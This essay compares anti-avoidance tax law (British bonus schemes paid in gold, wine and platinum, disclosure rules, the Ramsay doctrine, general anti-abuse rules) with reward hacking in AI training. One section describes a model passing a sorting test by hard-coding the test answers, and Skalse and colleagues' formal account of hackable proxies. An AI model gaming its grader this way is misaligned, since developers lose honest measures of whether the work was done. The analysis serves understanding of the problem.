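# General anti-avoidance rules versus closing tax loopholes one by one, and the lesson for grading AI systems

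## Tax avoidance, reward hacking and two ways to respond

Tax avoidance means arranging one's affairs to pay less tax than the legislature meant to collect, while staying within the letter of the law. Governments fight it in two main ways. They can pass a specific anti-avoidance rule, which closes one known scheme or a narrow family of schemes, or a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), which lets a tax authority or a court cancel a tax advantage from any arrangement that meets a general test of purpose, abuse or unreasonableness. Developers who train AI models by rewarding good answers face a similar choice when a model earns the reward without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. They can block that one exploit, or they can have a person or another model judge whether the task was done.

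Elliffe (2025), in *Legal Perspectives on the Enactment and Interpretation of General Anti-Avoidance Tax Laws*, cites a 2017 European Commission note suggesting that aggressive tax planning affected 17% of corporate income tax in the European Union, or about €50–70 billion a year.

### Avoidance, evasion and ordinary planning

The British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), distinguishes between evasion, avoidance and tax planning. Its *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019) defines evasion as deliberately not declaring what one owes, which is always illegal. Avoidance means bending the rules to gain an advantage that Parliament never intended, often through contrived transactions that serve little other purpose. Tax planning means using a relief for the purpose Parliament gave it, such as by paying into a pension or saving in an ISA, a tax-exempt savings account.

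An example that Elliffe takes from the legal scholar Christine Osterloh-Konrad shows the difference. German law lets landlords deduct the interest on a loan used to buy a rental property, but people who borrow to buy their own home get no deduction. Two families want to move into the same new building. Each buys one of two identical flats and rents it to the other family.

In an invented example, each family pays 20,000 a year in interest and charges the other 12,000 in rent. The rents cancel out, so each family has the same cash and the same kind of home as if it had moved into its own flat. But on paper each is a landlord with 12,000 of income and 20,000 of costs. If it can set the 8,000 loss against a salary taxed at 40%, it saves 3,200 a year.

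This is avoidance because nobody in the story has lied. It would be evasion if a family lived in its own flat and invented a tenant for the tax return. Deducting the interest on a second flat let to a stranger would be the intended use of the deduction.

Real cases are often less clear. Tax Policy Associates, a British non-profit, describes avoidance as using loopholes or other features of the tax system to save tax in a way Parliament didn't intend. It adds that this is a workable rule of thumb but probably can't become a legal definition. HMRC's *Avoidance Handling Process*, an internal manual, tells staff who are unsure about a case to refer it upwards and treat it as avoidance until someone decides otherwise. HMRC also says that most avoidance schemes don't work, and that their users may end up paying much more than the tax they tried to save. HMRC has an interest in people believing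 this, but a scheme can indeed follow the apparent wording of a statute and still lose in court on an ordinary reading of it.

### Why statutes leave gaps, and what a specific rule does about them

Some gaps are mistakes, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier compares to software bugs. In *Hacking the Tax Code*, he describes an error in the 2017 US tax act that left the families of dead service members with unexpected bills of $10,000 or more. Other gaps arise because separate provisions, or the laws of separate countries, can interact in a huge number of ways.

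Careful drafting would not remove them all. The German example contains no drafting error, since both rules make sense by themselves. Openings like this arise because the law has to attach different results to different legal forms (landlord or owner-occupier, income or capital, this year or next year), and taxpayers can often choose the form. Elliffe draws on the Norwegian scholar Frederik Zimmer, who argues that even perfect tax legislation would leave such openings. Elliffe also quotes Judith Freedman, who observes that excessive detail often creates more room for avoidance, presumably because each new distinction gives planners another boundary to arrange transactions around.

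A specific rule targets one known scheme. To stop the two families' swap, the legislature might deny the deduction to any landlord who lives in a home owned by their tenant. Three families could still get the deduction by renting in a ring, the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, because none of them would live in a home owned by their own tenant. The rule would also deny the deduction to two nurses who own flats in different cities, exchange jobs and rent each other's flats to live near work, even though their arrangement is not contrived.

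A new tax rule also normally applies only from its announcement or enactment onwards. Legislatures rarely tax people under a law that did not exist when they acted, because doing so undermines legal certainty. Suppose 2,000 families used the flat swap for three years before the new rule took effect, each avoiding 3,200 in tax per year. The treasury has lost 19.2 million, and the new rule recovers none of it. The authority can still argue in court that the scheme failed under the old law. If it loses, the families keep the money and the promoter who sold them the scheme keeps the fee.

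Passing the rule takes time as well. Schneier points out that legislatures are slower to fix mistakes than software companies. The slip affecting military families was still in the American tax code when he wrote, although everyone agreed it was a mistake. Tax authorities can sometimes move faster by issuing a ruling. When the 2017 act capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018, some taxpayers tried to pay their 2018 bills early, and the Internal Revenue Service ruled within days of the year's end that this mostly did not work. Sometimes nobody acts, and the loophole slowly becomes a normal way of doing business.

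The problem is at least as old as England's Statute of Uses of 1536, which followed decades of partial repairs. Feudal lords, above all the king, collected dues when land passed to an heir. To escape them, a landowner would convey his land to several trusted friends, who held it for his benefit (his "use") and, after his death, for whomever his will named. The friends owned the land jointly, so when one died the others still owned it and nobody inherited. *The Origins of the Statute of Uses* (Hannay, 2025) explains that the lord therefore lost the dues that came with inheritance. Acts of 1489 and 1504 restored the dues only where the owner had died without a will, so landowners could still avoid them by making one. By 1500 one senior lawyer thought that half the land in England was in uses, according to the Ames Foundation's *Uses and the Statute of Uses*, a Harvard lecture outline. The House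 of Commons rejected a compromise in 1532, but Henry VIII then won a test case that cast doubt on existing land titles, and Parliament gave in. The statute made the person who enjoyed the land its legal owner again. Its drafters had overlooked a side effect on ordinary land sales, so Parliament passed a second act in the same session, which conveyancers avoided by using a different form of sale. By the end of the century landowners had also found new ways to avoid the dues.

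The 1536 statute was sweeping, but it targeted only one device. The Irish version, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book as the *Statute of Uses 1634*, opens with a complaint about "subtill inventions and practices" and a long list of lost dues. The part with legal force applies only to land that one person holds for the use, confidence or trust of another.

### General rules and the two kinds of purpose

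With a GAAR, the legislature describes the abuse without specifying the scheme used to commit it. The IMF's *Introducing a General Anti-Avoidance Rule (GAAR)* (2016), a note on drafting such rules, describes a typical one as striking down otherwise lawful practices that undermine the intention of the tax law, and adds that the rule should not interfere with ordinary commercial transactions. Elliffe calls it a paradox that a taxpayer who has complied with every ordinary provision owes the tax precisely because the avoidance succeeded.

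Under a working GAAR, the German tax authority could refuse the deduction to both the original pair of flat-swappers and the ring of three on the same ground. It could also refuse the deduction for the first year, because the general rule would already have been law when the families signed their leases. Someone would still have to notice the scheme and prove the case.

What the tax authority must prove depends on the kind of purpose test. Under one kind, the court considers what the taxpayer was trying to achieve. Courts rarely have direct evidence of this, so they look at the circumstances. Elliffe lists the usual signs, including money that travels in a circle, steps with no business reason, deals between connected parties and short-lived arrangements. Under the other kind, the court considers the statute's purpose and whether the legislature would have contemplated this use of the provision.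 Elliffe treats this as a question of law and the surrounding circumstances as a question of fact. He argues that GAARs around the world generally combine the two tests, though some rely heavily on one.

The two tests can give different answers. A saver who opens an ISA may have no motive except to pay less tax. A test of the taxpayer's purpose alone would count against her, but a test of the statute's purpose would not, because Parliament created ISAs to be used this way. A rule based only on motive therefore threatens a good deal of ordinary tax planning. The weakness of a rule based only on the statute's purpose is that someone has to work out what the legislature was trying to achieve. Elliffe concedes that this is often hard in tax law, with its exceptions and interlocking provisions, and harder for a standalone provision than for a complete regime.

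The main objection to GAARs is uncertainty. People want to know what they owe before they act, and a general rule leaves part of the answer to a judge afterwards. Elliffe describes the choice as trading legal certainty against equality and fairness. Freedman (2014), in *Designing a General Anti-Abuse Rule*, still considers such rules essential because specific legislation will not catch every abuse, but she wants safeguards and would confine the rules to egregious cases. She does not see them as a way to rewrite a tax system. The *Toolkit for the Design and Effective Implementation* of these rules reports that many developing countries have had difficulty applying theirs, and ties success to a mature tax administration and a justice system with some specialist knowledge.

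Legislatures have adopted general anti-avoidance rules anyway. Prebble (2017), in *General Anti-Avoidance Rules*, collected the texts of more than sixty and noted that they had become increasingly popular during this century. Their form varies widely. Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, among others, examine a transaction and the tax benefit it produced. The United States looks at economic substance, meaning what a transaction changed apart from tax, while French law has a statutory concept of abuse. The European Union's anti-tax-avoidance directive also contains a general anti-abuse rule. ZEW, a German economic research institute, surveyed local tax experts and found that member states had adopted the directive's measures fairly consistently, with notable differences in strictness and scope. The number of statutes is little evidence of how often anyone uses them,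 or how successfully.

### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model, called the policy, produces an answer or takes an action. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, gives the result a numerical score called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make high-reward behaviour more likely. The designers' wishes affect training only through the reward, so after many rounds the model tends to do whatever the grader scores highly.

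Suppose a developer wants a model to write a program that sorts lists of numbers. The grader runs the program on five test lists and gives one point if all five come out in order. The model could write a sorting routine or, if it can read the test file, a program that recognises those five lists and prints stored answers. Both programs earn the point, but the second is useless on any other list. Earning a high training reward without doing what the designers wanted is called reward hacking.

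Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare the true reward, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy, which is what the training procedure measures. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the others. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner values those outcomes at 1 and 2. Leaving something out of the proxy does not always create a loophole, though. If the robot simply picks a fixed set of rooms, a proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is not hackable.

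Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy may assign any probabilities to its actions, a proxy is unhackable in only two uninteresting cases: it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This resembles Zimmer's claim about perfect tax legislation, though Zimmer argues from examples and does not prove it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since a proxy counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists at all, even if training never reaches it. As evidence that training sometimes does, they cite earlier experiments in which Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies for several environments and observed reward hacking in five of nine settings.

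A developer who catches the sorting trick can write a reward patch, which is a change to the reward, the tests or the environment that blocks this one exploit. Hiding the test file would work, at least until the model finds another exploit. The developer can also use a judgment-based grader, a person or model that reads the program and decides whether it really sorts lists. Such a grader can reject a trick that nobody has seen before, but it can also make mistakes. Its score is also a proxy, so the theorem applies to it as much as to the five tests. Tax legislatures have faced a similar choice for much longer. They have to decide when to list forbidden moves and when to have judges and officials assess purpose.

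## Britain: bonuses paid in gold, wine and platinum, and the duty to disclose schemes

Britain had no general anti-avoidance rule until 2013. *Tax avoidance* (Seely, 2015), a briefing for members of Parliament, describes how governments instead passed a specific rule against each scheme as it came to light. The clearest example is the series of rules on National Insurance, a compulsory levy on earnings that employers and employees both pay.

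Before 1985, employers paid no National Insurance contributions on earnings above an upper limit, so they owed nothing extra on a large bonus for a well-paid banker. The government then removed the limit for employers. By 1994 they paid 10.2%, so a £100,000 cash bonus cost the firm £110,200. But the regulations exempted payments in kind. According to *EIM12000*, a page of HMRC's staff manual, an employer would typically buy an asset that was easy to sell and unlikely to lose value, and give it to the employee, who quickly turned it into cash. Employees' own contributions still had a ceiling, so for highly paid staff the saving went to the employer. Most of these employers also claimed they didn't have to deduct income tax from the bonus, because a benefit in kind was not a payment.

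### One asset after another

A minister's written answer in Hansard (1997), the parliamentary record, lists the patches from 1991, when the government made a wide range of financial instruments liable to contributions, including gilts (British government bonds), insurance policies and shares in companies other than the employer. Macintyre (1994), in *Lilley corks up chateau-bottled bonuses*, dates the first tightening, on gilts, to 1988.

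Employers switched to paying bonuses in commodities. By March 1993 an MP wanted the government to punish companies that paid in cocoa beans or gold bullion. The minister replied that the government had already acted in 1991 and could tighten the law again if necessary (Hansard, 1993).

Other firms kept using insurance and worked around the new wording, which made contributions due when an employer gave an employee an interest in a life policy. In the scheme considered by the High Court in *Tullett & Tokyo Forex International Ltd & Ors v Secretary Of State* (2000), the employer took out a policy with a premium of about £100 and gave the employee the benefit of it while it was still worth very little, so the contributions came to almost nothing. The employer then bought gilts worth as much as the intended bonus and transferred them to the insurer as an extra premium. This made the policy worth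 the whole bonus, but the employer could argue that it was giving away no new interest because the employee already had the benefit of the policy. Employees usually cashed in the policy at once. About £350 million was at stake in this case and others like it.

In 1993 the government added commodities that trade on a recognised investment exchange or the London bullion market. That covered gold, so companies turned to diamonds and fine wine. Cope and Chote describe the diamond version in *Bankers resigned to bonuses crackdown*. The employer bought diamonds that stayed in Switzerland, because bringing them to Britain would have incurred VAT. The employee received a sales contract and asked the bank to sell the diamonds and send the cash to an account in Britain.

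On 23 August 1994 Peter Lilley, the social security secretary, announced that gemstones, and alcohol on which nobody had paid British duty, would count as earnings from midnight. The schemes worked only if firms could get the wine without paying duty, so the rule did not need to cover all alcohol, and a case of claret from an ordinary merchant presumably remained a payment in kind. Macintyre reports an estimate that wine and jewels were costing the government £50 million a year. Officials also reckoned that avoidance schemes might account for over half of the £500 million that big City firms had paid in bonuses in the past year. Half of that at 10.2% is only about £25 million, so the two estimates are consistent only if the schemes covered nearly all City bonuses or were also common elsewhere.

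Lilley's difficulty was that employers could replace one saleable asset with another at little cost. The slowness of legislatures, which Schneier complains about, was not the obstacle here, because Lilley acted overnight through regulations. Bankers disagreed about whether devising another scheme was worthwhile. One told Cope and Chote that there was no point in developing something else "only for the Government to jump on it". Others expected the next schemes to use offshore life policies or indefinite loans of antique furniture.

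Antiques and oriental carpets came next, according to *Loophole could mean more bonuses in gold*, a report in The Independent from the mid-1990s. Officials had begun writing to companies to find out whether the carpets had ever existed. On 5 April 1995 an MP asked Lilley about salaries paid in antiques and works of art. Lilley answered that any asset with "trading arrangements" would count as earnings from the following day (Hansard, 1995).

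The consultancy Croxtons offered to pay bonuses in gold and unit trusts, although both were already on the government's list. Under its "Groucho Plan", the employer would pay the bonus as "liquidated damages in advance", which The Independent compared to a loyalty payment made at the start of the period instead of the end. The plan apparently relied on relabelling the payment, so adding more assets to the list would not have stopped it.

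The government's last patch in the series, in December 1996, covered an employer's own shares and share options. Cope and Chote had pointed out more than two years earlier that this route was still open. The Inland Revenue, which later became part of HMRC, expected the change to save about £30 million a year. The minister who gave Parliament that figure offered none for the earlier patches. He explained that employers did not have to identify which payments were bonuses, and that their reactions to each measure made long-term estimates unreliable. If employers responded to a ban on diamonds by paying the same bonuses in carpets, for example, the ban would raise little money.

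### From naming assets to describing them

Unlike the earlier regulations, the 1995 regulation named no particular asset. It took its definition of trading arrangements from income tax law, and the judge quoted that definition in the High Court's *NMB Holdings Ltd v Secretary Of State For Social Security* (2000). Trading arrangements are arrangements whose purpose is to enable the recipient to obtain an amount similar to what the employer spent on the asset. An amount counts as similar if it is not substantially less.

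Suppose an employer gives an employee a carpet bought for £50,000 and has arranged for a dealer to buy it from her for £49,000. The employer owes contributions, as it would on a stamp collection or a shipment of cocoa beans with a similar arrangement. If nobody has arranged a sale and she keeps the carpet in her living room, it remains a payment in kind.

Income tax law changed in a similar way. From 25 May 1994, employers who paid employees in "tradeable" assets had to deduct tax under PAYE ("pay as you earn"), the system for collecting tax from wages. From 6 April 1998 the rules applied instead to "readily convertible" assets, broadly those that an employee can easily turn into money. The National Insurance regulations adopted the newer concept in October 1998, and HMRC traces today's PAYE provisions back to it.

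This is still a specific anti-avoidance rule, because it deals with one manoeuvre, paying people in things they are going to sell. But an employer can no longer escape it by switching to a different thing. Such a rule would have been harder to write in 1988, when officials had dealt only with gilts. By 1995 they had seen gold, diamonds, wine and antiques, and it was clear that the schemes depended on a quick resale at a predictable price.

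### The platinum sponge case

On seven occasions between May 1994 and April 1997, NMB Holdings gave its directors bonuses in platinum sponge, a porous form of the metal, on the advice of its auditors, Touche Ross (later Deloitte & Touche). The company first set each bonus as a sum of money. On day one it asked a bank to buy platinum worth that sum at that morning's price, and paid for it. On day two it transferred the platinum to the directors, who sold it back to the bank for cash. The metal stayed in Hong Kong throughout.

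Neither the company nor the directors had any use for platinum sponge. NMB chose it because the 1993 change to the regulations covered only commodities with a recognised exchange, and platinum sponge had none.

In September 1998 the social security secretary decided that NMB owed contributions on all seven bonuses. NMB appealed to the High Court, where Mr Justice Langley dismissed the appeal in July 2000. His decision was final under the statute.

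Langley relied mainly on the Ramsay doctrine, a line of case law that lets judges disregard steps with no commercial purpose in a pre-arranged series. NMB had decided to pay cash and its directors had received cash. Once Langley disregarded the day the bonuses were held in platinum, they were an ordinary payment of earnings. He added that the scheme would have failed anyway for bonuses paid after the 1995 patch, because the buy-back was a trading arrangement. NMB objected that the directors could have sold the platinum without the bank's help, so the arrangements had not "enabled" them to do anything. Langley answered that people can make arrangements for a purpose even if the arrangements turn out to be unnecessary.

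NMB also argued that because the government had gone through the exemption for payments in kind and removed the assets it objected to, it had permitted the ones it left alone. Langley rejected this because it ignored "the ingenuity of tax advisers", and he considered the statute's purpose instead. The exemption also covered board and lodging, and he saw force in the government's suggestion that it was for things an employee would consume, or keep and use. He could not imagine Parliament granting the exemption to this scheme. Still, a legislature that keeps adding to a list of excluded assets invites NMB's argument, and a judge who reads statutes more literally might accept it.

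The decision meant that NMB's scheme had never worked, even before the 1995 patch. Ministers could not have counted on this when the bonuses began. The final decision came six years after the first payment, and in 1999 another High Court judge, in the income tax case *DTE Financial Services v Wilson*, had refused to apply the Ramsay doctrine to a fairly similar scheme. That ruling was still under appeal when Langley ruled on NMB's scheme.

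### A threat against schemes that did not exist yet

The new definitions did not end the search for ways to pay bonuses without tax. The Labour government had consulted on a general anti-avoidance rule in 1998 and dropped the idea the following year. On 2 December 2004 Dawn Primarolo, the Paymaster General (a Treasury minister), announced legislation, effective that day, against the bonus schemes that officials already knew about. This was normal practice, but she also gave notice that if anyone devised new arrangements to avoid paying the proper tax and National Insurance on rewards from employment, the government would legislate against those too, "where necessary from today".

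Suppose an adviser invents a scheme in 2006, an employer uses it for bonuses in March 2007, and HMRC finds out in 2008. If Parliament closed the loophole only for future payments, the employer would keep the tax it saved in 2007. Under Primarolo's statement, it might have to pay that tax, because it paid the bonuses after 2 December 2004. A firm considering the scheme has to weigh the expected saving against the fee and the chance that Parliament will tax the bonuses retrospectively. If firms believe the threat, the government may rarely have to carry it out.

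The House of Commons Treasury Committee thought the statement amounted to a general anti-avoidance rule for rewards from employment, although the government had taken no new powers. A minister's statement does not change anyone's tax bill, so Parliament still had to pass each backdated law, and the government needed a separate act in 2006 to allow backdating for National Insurance. The statement also removed much of the certainty that specific rules are meant to provide.

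In 2009 HMRC estimated that the statement had brought in over £300 million in extra revenue. The evaluation, as quoted by Seely, acknowledged that people who avoid tax try not to be identified, so it is hard to say whom the policy affected. Other measures also came before and after the statement. Earlier patches had already begun to change behaviour, although the evaluators thought the change might not have lasted without the threat of backdating. The £300 million is therefore best read as a rough estimate from the department that ran the policy.

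The threat also depended on later governments being willing to repeat it, and by 2011 a new government regarded such retrospective law as wholly exceptional. Dave Hartnett, a senior HMRC official, recalled "complete uproar" in parts of the tax industry when Primarolo made the statement. But in 2011 some tax professionals suggested reviving or adapting it as an alternative to a long and complicated new law on disguised pay. A House of Lords committee took this mainly as a sign of how much they disliked the law.

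### Disclosure as faster patching

A government can legislate only against schemes it knows about, which was often a serious problem before 2004. Hartnett said an adviser might secretly sell a scheme to no more than 30 large companies, and officials might see it only two or three years later. Commentators told the *Financial Times* that accountants also advised clients to file their tax returns at the last minute, so that the claims arrived together before anyone could close the loophole.

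The Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) regime took effect on 1 August 2004. A promoter whose scheme met certain criteria had to describe it to the tax authority shortly after selling it, including the transactions involved and the provisions it relied on. The authority gave the scheme a reference number, which the promoter passed to its clients to put on their tax returns. A scheme could be notifiable even if it was legally effective. The criteria included whether a tax advantage was a main benefit, and at first they applied only to schemes involving employment or certain financial products.

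The officials who designed DOTAS called the old method "plug and fix" and expected it to continue, but they wanted to start closing each scheme sooner. Suppose a scheme costs the treasury £5 million a month. The loss is £150 million if officials discover and close it after 30 months, but £10 million if a promoter discloses it after two months and they close it then. Earlier closure also gives the promoter less time to earn back the cost of designing the scheme.

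In 2005 Hartnett gave examples of disclosed schemes. One used partnerships to claim tax allowances on computer equipment, and ministers were able to stop it in that year's Finance Bill. Another put £250 million of tax at stake for a single user, while a third would have saved at most £1,900 a year. He later told a House of Lords committee about a banker whose firm had been preparing to wipe out its tax bill for the year with a scheme that the government then blocked. This was the third time disclosure had led to one of the bank's schemes being blocked, and its board was likely to give up aggressive avoidance. Hartnett was defending his own policy, and one banker's story proves little, but it shows how faster patching could make avoidance a poor investment.

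The main figures also look encouraging at first sight. Promoters and users disclosed 607 direct-tax schemes in 2005/06, the peak year, and fewer than 55 in 2013/14. Narrower criteria cannot explain the fall, because the government widened the duty in August 2006 to cover all of income tax, corporation tax and capital gains tax. Seely thinks the main reason was probably DOTAS's early success in undermining much of the industry, which left a stubborn minority of advisers and clients.

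A fall in the number of disclosed schemes can mean that promoters are selling fewer schemes or that they are disclosing fewer of them. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in November 2012 that promoters had disclosed over 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years. Many were variations on older ones, adapted after changes in the law. The audit office found no evidence that people were using such schemes less, although it credited DOTAS with helping HMRC to close loopholes. The large accountancy firms had become less active, and by then small specialists promoted most schemes.

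In 2011 Hartnett made the strongest claim for the regime, telling the Lords committee that over five years disclosures had informed 62 anti-avoidance measures that blocked £12.5 billion of avoidance. That is about one measure a month, each blocking roughly £200 million on average. Researchers at the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation replied in 2012 that it was unclear what the £12.5 billion represented. It could, for example, be the tax that people would have avoided if every scheme had stayed open. If so, the figure doesn't show how many users moved to a different scheme. That same gap made ministers unwilling to estimate savings from the bonus patches.

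In 2006 HMRC attributed the sharp decline in employment schemes to DOTAS combined with Primarolo's statement. The two came four months apart and affected many of the same employers, so their effects are very hard to separate. HMRC also mentioned changes in corporate governance, and Seely adds the state of the economy, the tax burden and what people think they stand to gain. The low count for 2013/14 includes several months when the new general anti-abuse rule was already in force. The evidence supports the claim that officials learned about many schemes sooner and closed some quickly, but how much avoidance this prevented is unknown.

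### Avoiding disclosure itself

Because disclosure made a scheme less valuable, promoters had a reason to design around the disclosure rules as well. HMRC expected this, and in 2006 it asked promoters for examples of schemes they had decided fell just short of the criteria for disclosure. They provided none, and HMRC accepted that they had legitimate reasons, such as client confidentiality.

Enforcement was weak. According to the National Audit Office, in about five years from September 2007 HMRC opened 365 enquiries into promoters it suspected of breaking the disclosure rules, and imposed 11 penalties of £5,000 each, a total of £55,000. In most of these enquiries HMRC found no failure to comply. A promoter could also escape a penalty by getting a legal opinion that its scheme did not need disclosing, since this could count as a reasonable excuse. Other promoters treated the penalty as a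 cost of business, which is one reason the government raised the maximum in 2011.

Promoters could also hide a scheme's users. From 2011 they had to give HMRC lists of their clients, but a client might be an offshore company that passed the scheme on to others. HMRC could not compel that company to pass on the scheme's reference number, and could not tell from the list who was actually avoiding tax. In 2013 the government patched DOTAS again so that HMRC could ask promoters who was behind an intermediary.

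The purpose of disclosure was also changing. David Gauke, a Treasury minister, argued in 2012 that many of the schemes still on sale did not work under existing law. HMRC could defeat these without a new rule, but winning in court could take years, and users kept the money until then.

The barrister Jolyon Maugham used simplified figures to explain why this delay mattered. A taxpayer with an income of 100 borrows 20 from a bank and another 80 that goes round in a circle within the scheme. He claims a loss of 100, which cancels his income and saves him 40 in tax. After repaying the bank 21, including interest, he has 19 to spend. The scheme may eventually fail, but not for a long time.

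In 2014 Parliament let HMRC issue accelerated payment notices, which require scheme users to pay the disputed tax before the courts decide. Maugham's taxpayer now has to pay the 40 and still owes the bank 21, so unless he wins he is 21 behind instead of 19 ahead.

But HMRC could issue these notices for any scheme within DOTAS, so the reform also gave promoters more reason to keep their schemes outside it. Maugham observed later that year that promoters were "searching high and low for schemes" that needed no disclosure. The Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body for tax advisers, warned of the same risk. In December 2014 the government responded with more changes to the disclosure rules, including updated criteria, and a new enforcement team.

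### Property118

Property118, an unregulated firm that sold tax planning to landlords, never disclosed its arrangements to HMRC. Much of their appeal came from a 2015 act that stopped individual landlords deducting residential mortgage interest from rental income. These landlords now get a credit at the basic rate of income tax instead, while companies can still deduct the interest.

A landlord who pays tax at 40% and has £50,000 of rent, £30,000 of interest and no other costs makes a profit of £20,000. Her tax is £14,000, which is £20,000 on the rent minus a £6,000 credit. A company with the same figures would pay at most £5,000, though the landlord would normally owe more tax when she took the money out of it.

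But moving the properties into a company can trigger capital gains tax on their rise in value, unless the landlord qualifies for a relief by taking shares in exchange. The company may also need new mortgages, and landlords worried that refinancing could put the relief at risk.

The First-tier Tribunal's *Property 118 Limited & Anor v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026) describes the arrangement that Property118 sold to landlords. The landlords kept the legal title and the mortgages, but declared that they held the properties on trust for a new company. An extended version added a circular loan, completed within a day. A lender advanced money to the landlords, the landlords lent the same amount to the company, and the company repaid the lender. The company then owed the landlords money, so they could later take cash out of it as loan repayments, free of income tax.

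HMRC decided that these arrangements were notifiable and gave them reference numbers in February 2024. In July it issued a "stop notice", which made it a criminal offence for Property118 to keep promoting them. The firm and the barristers' chambers it worked with appealed against the reference numbers.

A central question was whether the arrangements met the test for standardised tax products. The test requires standard documents, and also that either the main purpose of the arrangements is to obtain a tax advantage or people would be unlikely to enter into them without expecting one. The tribunal has to consider what an informed observer could reasonably conclude.

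On 31 July 2026 the tribunal allowed the appeals and cancelled the reference numbers. It accepted that the documents were standard templates and that a tax advantage was a main benefit, according to Tax Policy Associates' *Property118's tribunal win* (2026). But it found two main purposes, getting the capital gains relief in full and avoiding the need to refinance, so tax was *a* main purpose but not *the* main purpose. The tribunal also found that at least some landlords would have gone ahead without one or more of the tax advantages.

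Some of the landlords' evidence supports this. Jackie Prescott, who ran a student housing business, had cheap mortgages, and her partners would have struggled to get new ones. Her broker had warned her that remortgaging would cost about £250,000 in fees. Property118's representative, quoted in Mortgage Solutions' *Property118 wins tribunal appeal over HMRC landlord incorporation notices* (2026), also argued that tax was "one part of a much wider commercial decision". But another witness, Deborah Brown, had no mortgages on her properties, so she had nothing to refinance.

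Tax Policy Associates argues that the tribunal confused the purpose of the arrangements with the way they worked. In its view, avoiding a refinancing may explain why a landlord chose this route into a company, but not why she wanted a company. It adds that the legal test is whether the arrangements as a whole would be unlikely without the tax advantage, and that the existence of some willing users is not enough to decide this. The organisation is not neutral, having publicly criticised Property118 since 2023. But its second point looks strong, because the alternative test has little use if it does not cover schemes in which tax is one of several main purposes.

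The decision did not settle whether the arrangements save any tax, and HMRC is still enquiring into the landlords. It sets no precedent, and HMRC had 56 days to ask for permission to appeal. But Property118 has started selling the arrangements again, and HMRC can no longer rely on the reference numbers to issue accelerated payment notices to Property118's clients, because those numbers are gone. HMRC had already missed its deadline for penalising the failure to disclose.

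DOTAS mostly avoids having to define tax avoidance by using more mechanical tests, such as whether the documents are standard. Here, though, the result still depended on a judgment about purpose. The result also came very late for a system designed to give early warning. According to Tax Policy Associates, most of the landlords had set up their companies between 2017 and 2020, at least three years before HMRC issued the reference numbers.

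## Britain's general anti-abuse rule of 2013

The Ramsay doctrine, which Mr Justice Langley used against the platinum sponge bonuses, was for a while the nearest thing Britain had to a general anti-avoidance rule. Judges created the doctrine and later narrowed it. Parliament passed a general rule only after more than fifteen years of argument.

### What the courts built

In the 1970s promoters began selling tax avoidance schemes to people who had already made a taxable gain. Seely quotes an explanation by the Tax Law Review Committee, a group under the Institute for Fiscal Studies research institute. It was too late for these people to plan the original deal differently, so the promoters sold them a loss to set against the gain. The loss had to exist only on paper, because a real one would have left the buyer no better off.

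In simplified figures, a taxpayer with a gain of £100,000 buys two linked assets, designed so that one will rise by £100,000 and the other will fall by the same amount. The rise is exempt from tax, but she claims the fall as a loss and sets it against her real gain. Apart from the fee she paid the promoter, her wealth hasn't changed.

In *Ramsay* (1981) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to allow a loss of this kind. Each step in the scheme was legally valid, so a judge examining them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The Lords held that when people intend a series of steps to operate together, a court can look at the series as a whole. In this case it produced neither a gain nor a loss.

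*Furniss v Dawson* (1984) extended the doctrine to transactions that did not run in a circle. A taxpayer wanted to sell shares to an independent buyer, but a direct sale would have triggered capital gains tax. He instead exchanged them for shares in an offshore company, which sold the original shares to the buyer. The law postponed the tax on such exchanges, and he hoped to postpone it indefinitely. The Lords ignored the offshore company, because its only function was to avoid tax, and taxed him as if he had sold the shares directly. The doctrine now amounted to a test of the taxpayer's purpose, and it seemed to apply throughout tax law.

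Dixon (2013), in *The United Kingdom's General Anti-Abuse Rule in Tax*, traces the Lords' retreat from a broad reading of Ramsay to *Craven v White* in the late 1980s, when a majority refused to turn Ramsay into a power to tax the economic result of any transaction. In *Westmoreland v MacNiven* (2001), Lord Hoffmann objected to treating Ramsay as a principle that overrode all tax law regardless of a provision's wording or purpose. He thought the courts had no constitutional authority to create such a principle. By 2004 the Lords had settled on treating Ramsay as ordinary statutory interpretation. Under this approach, a judge interprets the provision in light of its purpose, then asks whether the transaction, viewed realistically, fits that meaning.

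A statute might give a deduction to anyone who holds a certain licence on 5 April, and a taxpayer might buy one on 4 April, having already agreed to sell it back on 6 April. Under *Furniss* a court could have ignored the purchase, since it had no commercial purpose. Under the later approach the court first has to decide whether the provision requires anything more than holding the licence on that day. If it doesn't, the taxpayer gets the deduction.

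Dixon thinks this harmed the tax authority less than it might seem, because the authority kept winning most of the important cases. In *Scottish Provident* (2004), for example, the planners had added a small risk that their scheme would not be completed so that they could deny it was pre-arranged, but the Lords still treated the scheme as a whole.

### Why the government refused a general rule in 1999

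The Tax Law Review Committee proposed a statutory rule in November 1997. The committee disliked judge-made doctrine because nobody could predict how the courts would develop it, and each new decision also applied to transactions people had already carried out.

The committee's version combined the two kinds of purpose test. It would have applied only if tax avoidance was a main purpose of the whole transaction or the sole purpose of one of its steps, and it would have exempted anything consistent with Parliament's intention. To protect taxpayers, the committee wanted only the tax authority's head office to be able to invoke the rule at first, and the office would have to say which ordinary transaction it proposed to tax instead. If several were suitable, it would have to choose the one with the lowest tax. Taxpayers could ask in advance whether the rule would apply, a procedure known as clearance,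 and appeal to an independent tribunal if the answer was unfavourable.

In October 1998 the Inland Revenue published its own plan for a general anti-avoidance rule, which would at first have covered only companies. The Revenue complained that early users of avoidance schemes "stand to gain a lot while risking little", because specific rules come too late to recover their tax. It did not expect a general rule to replace specific ones entirely.

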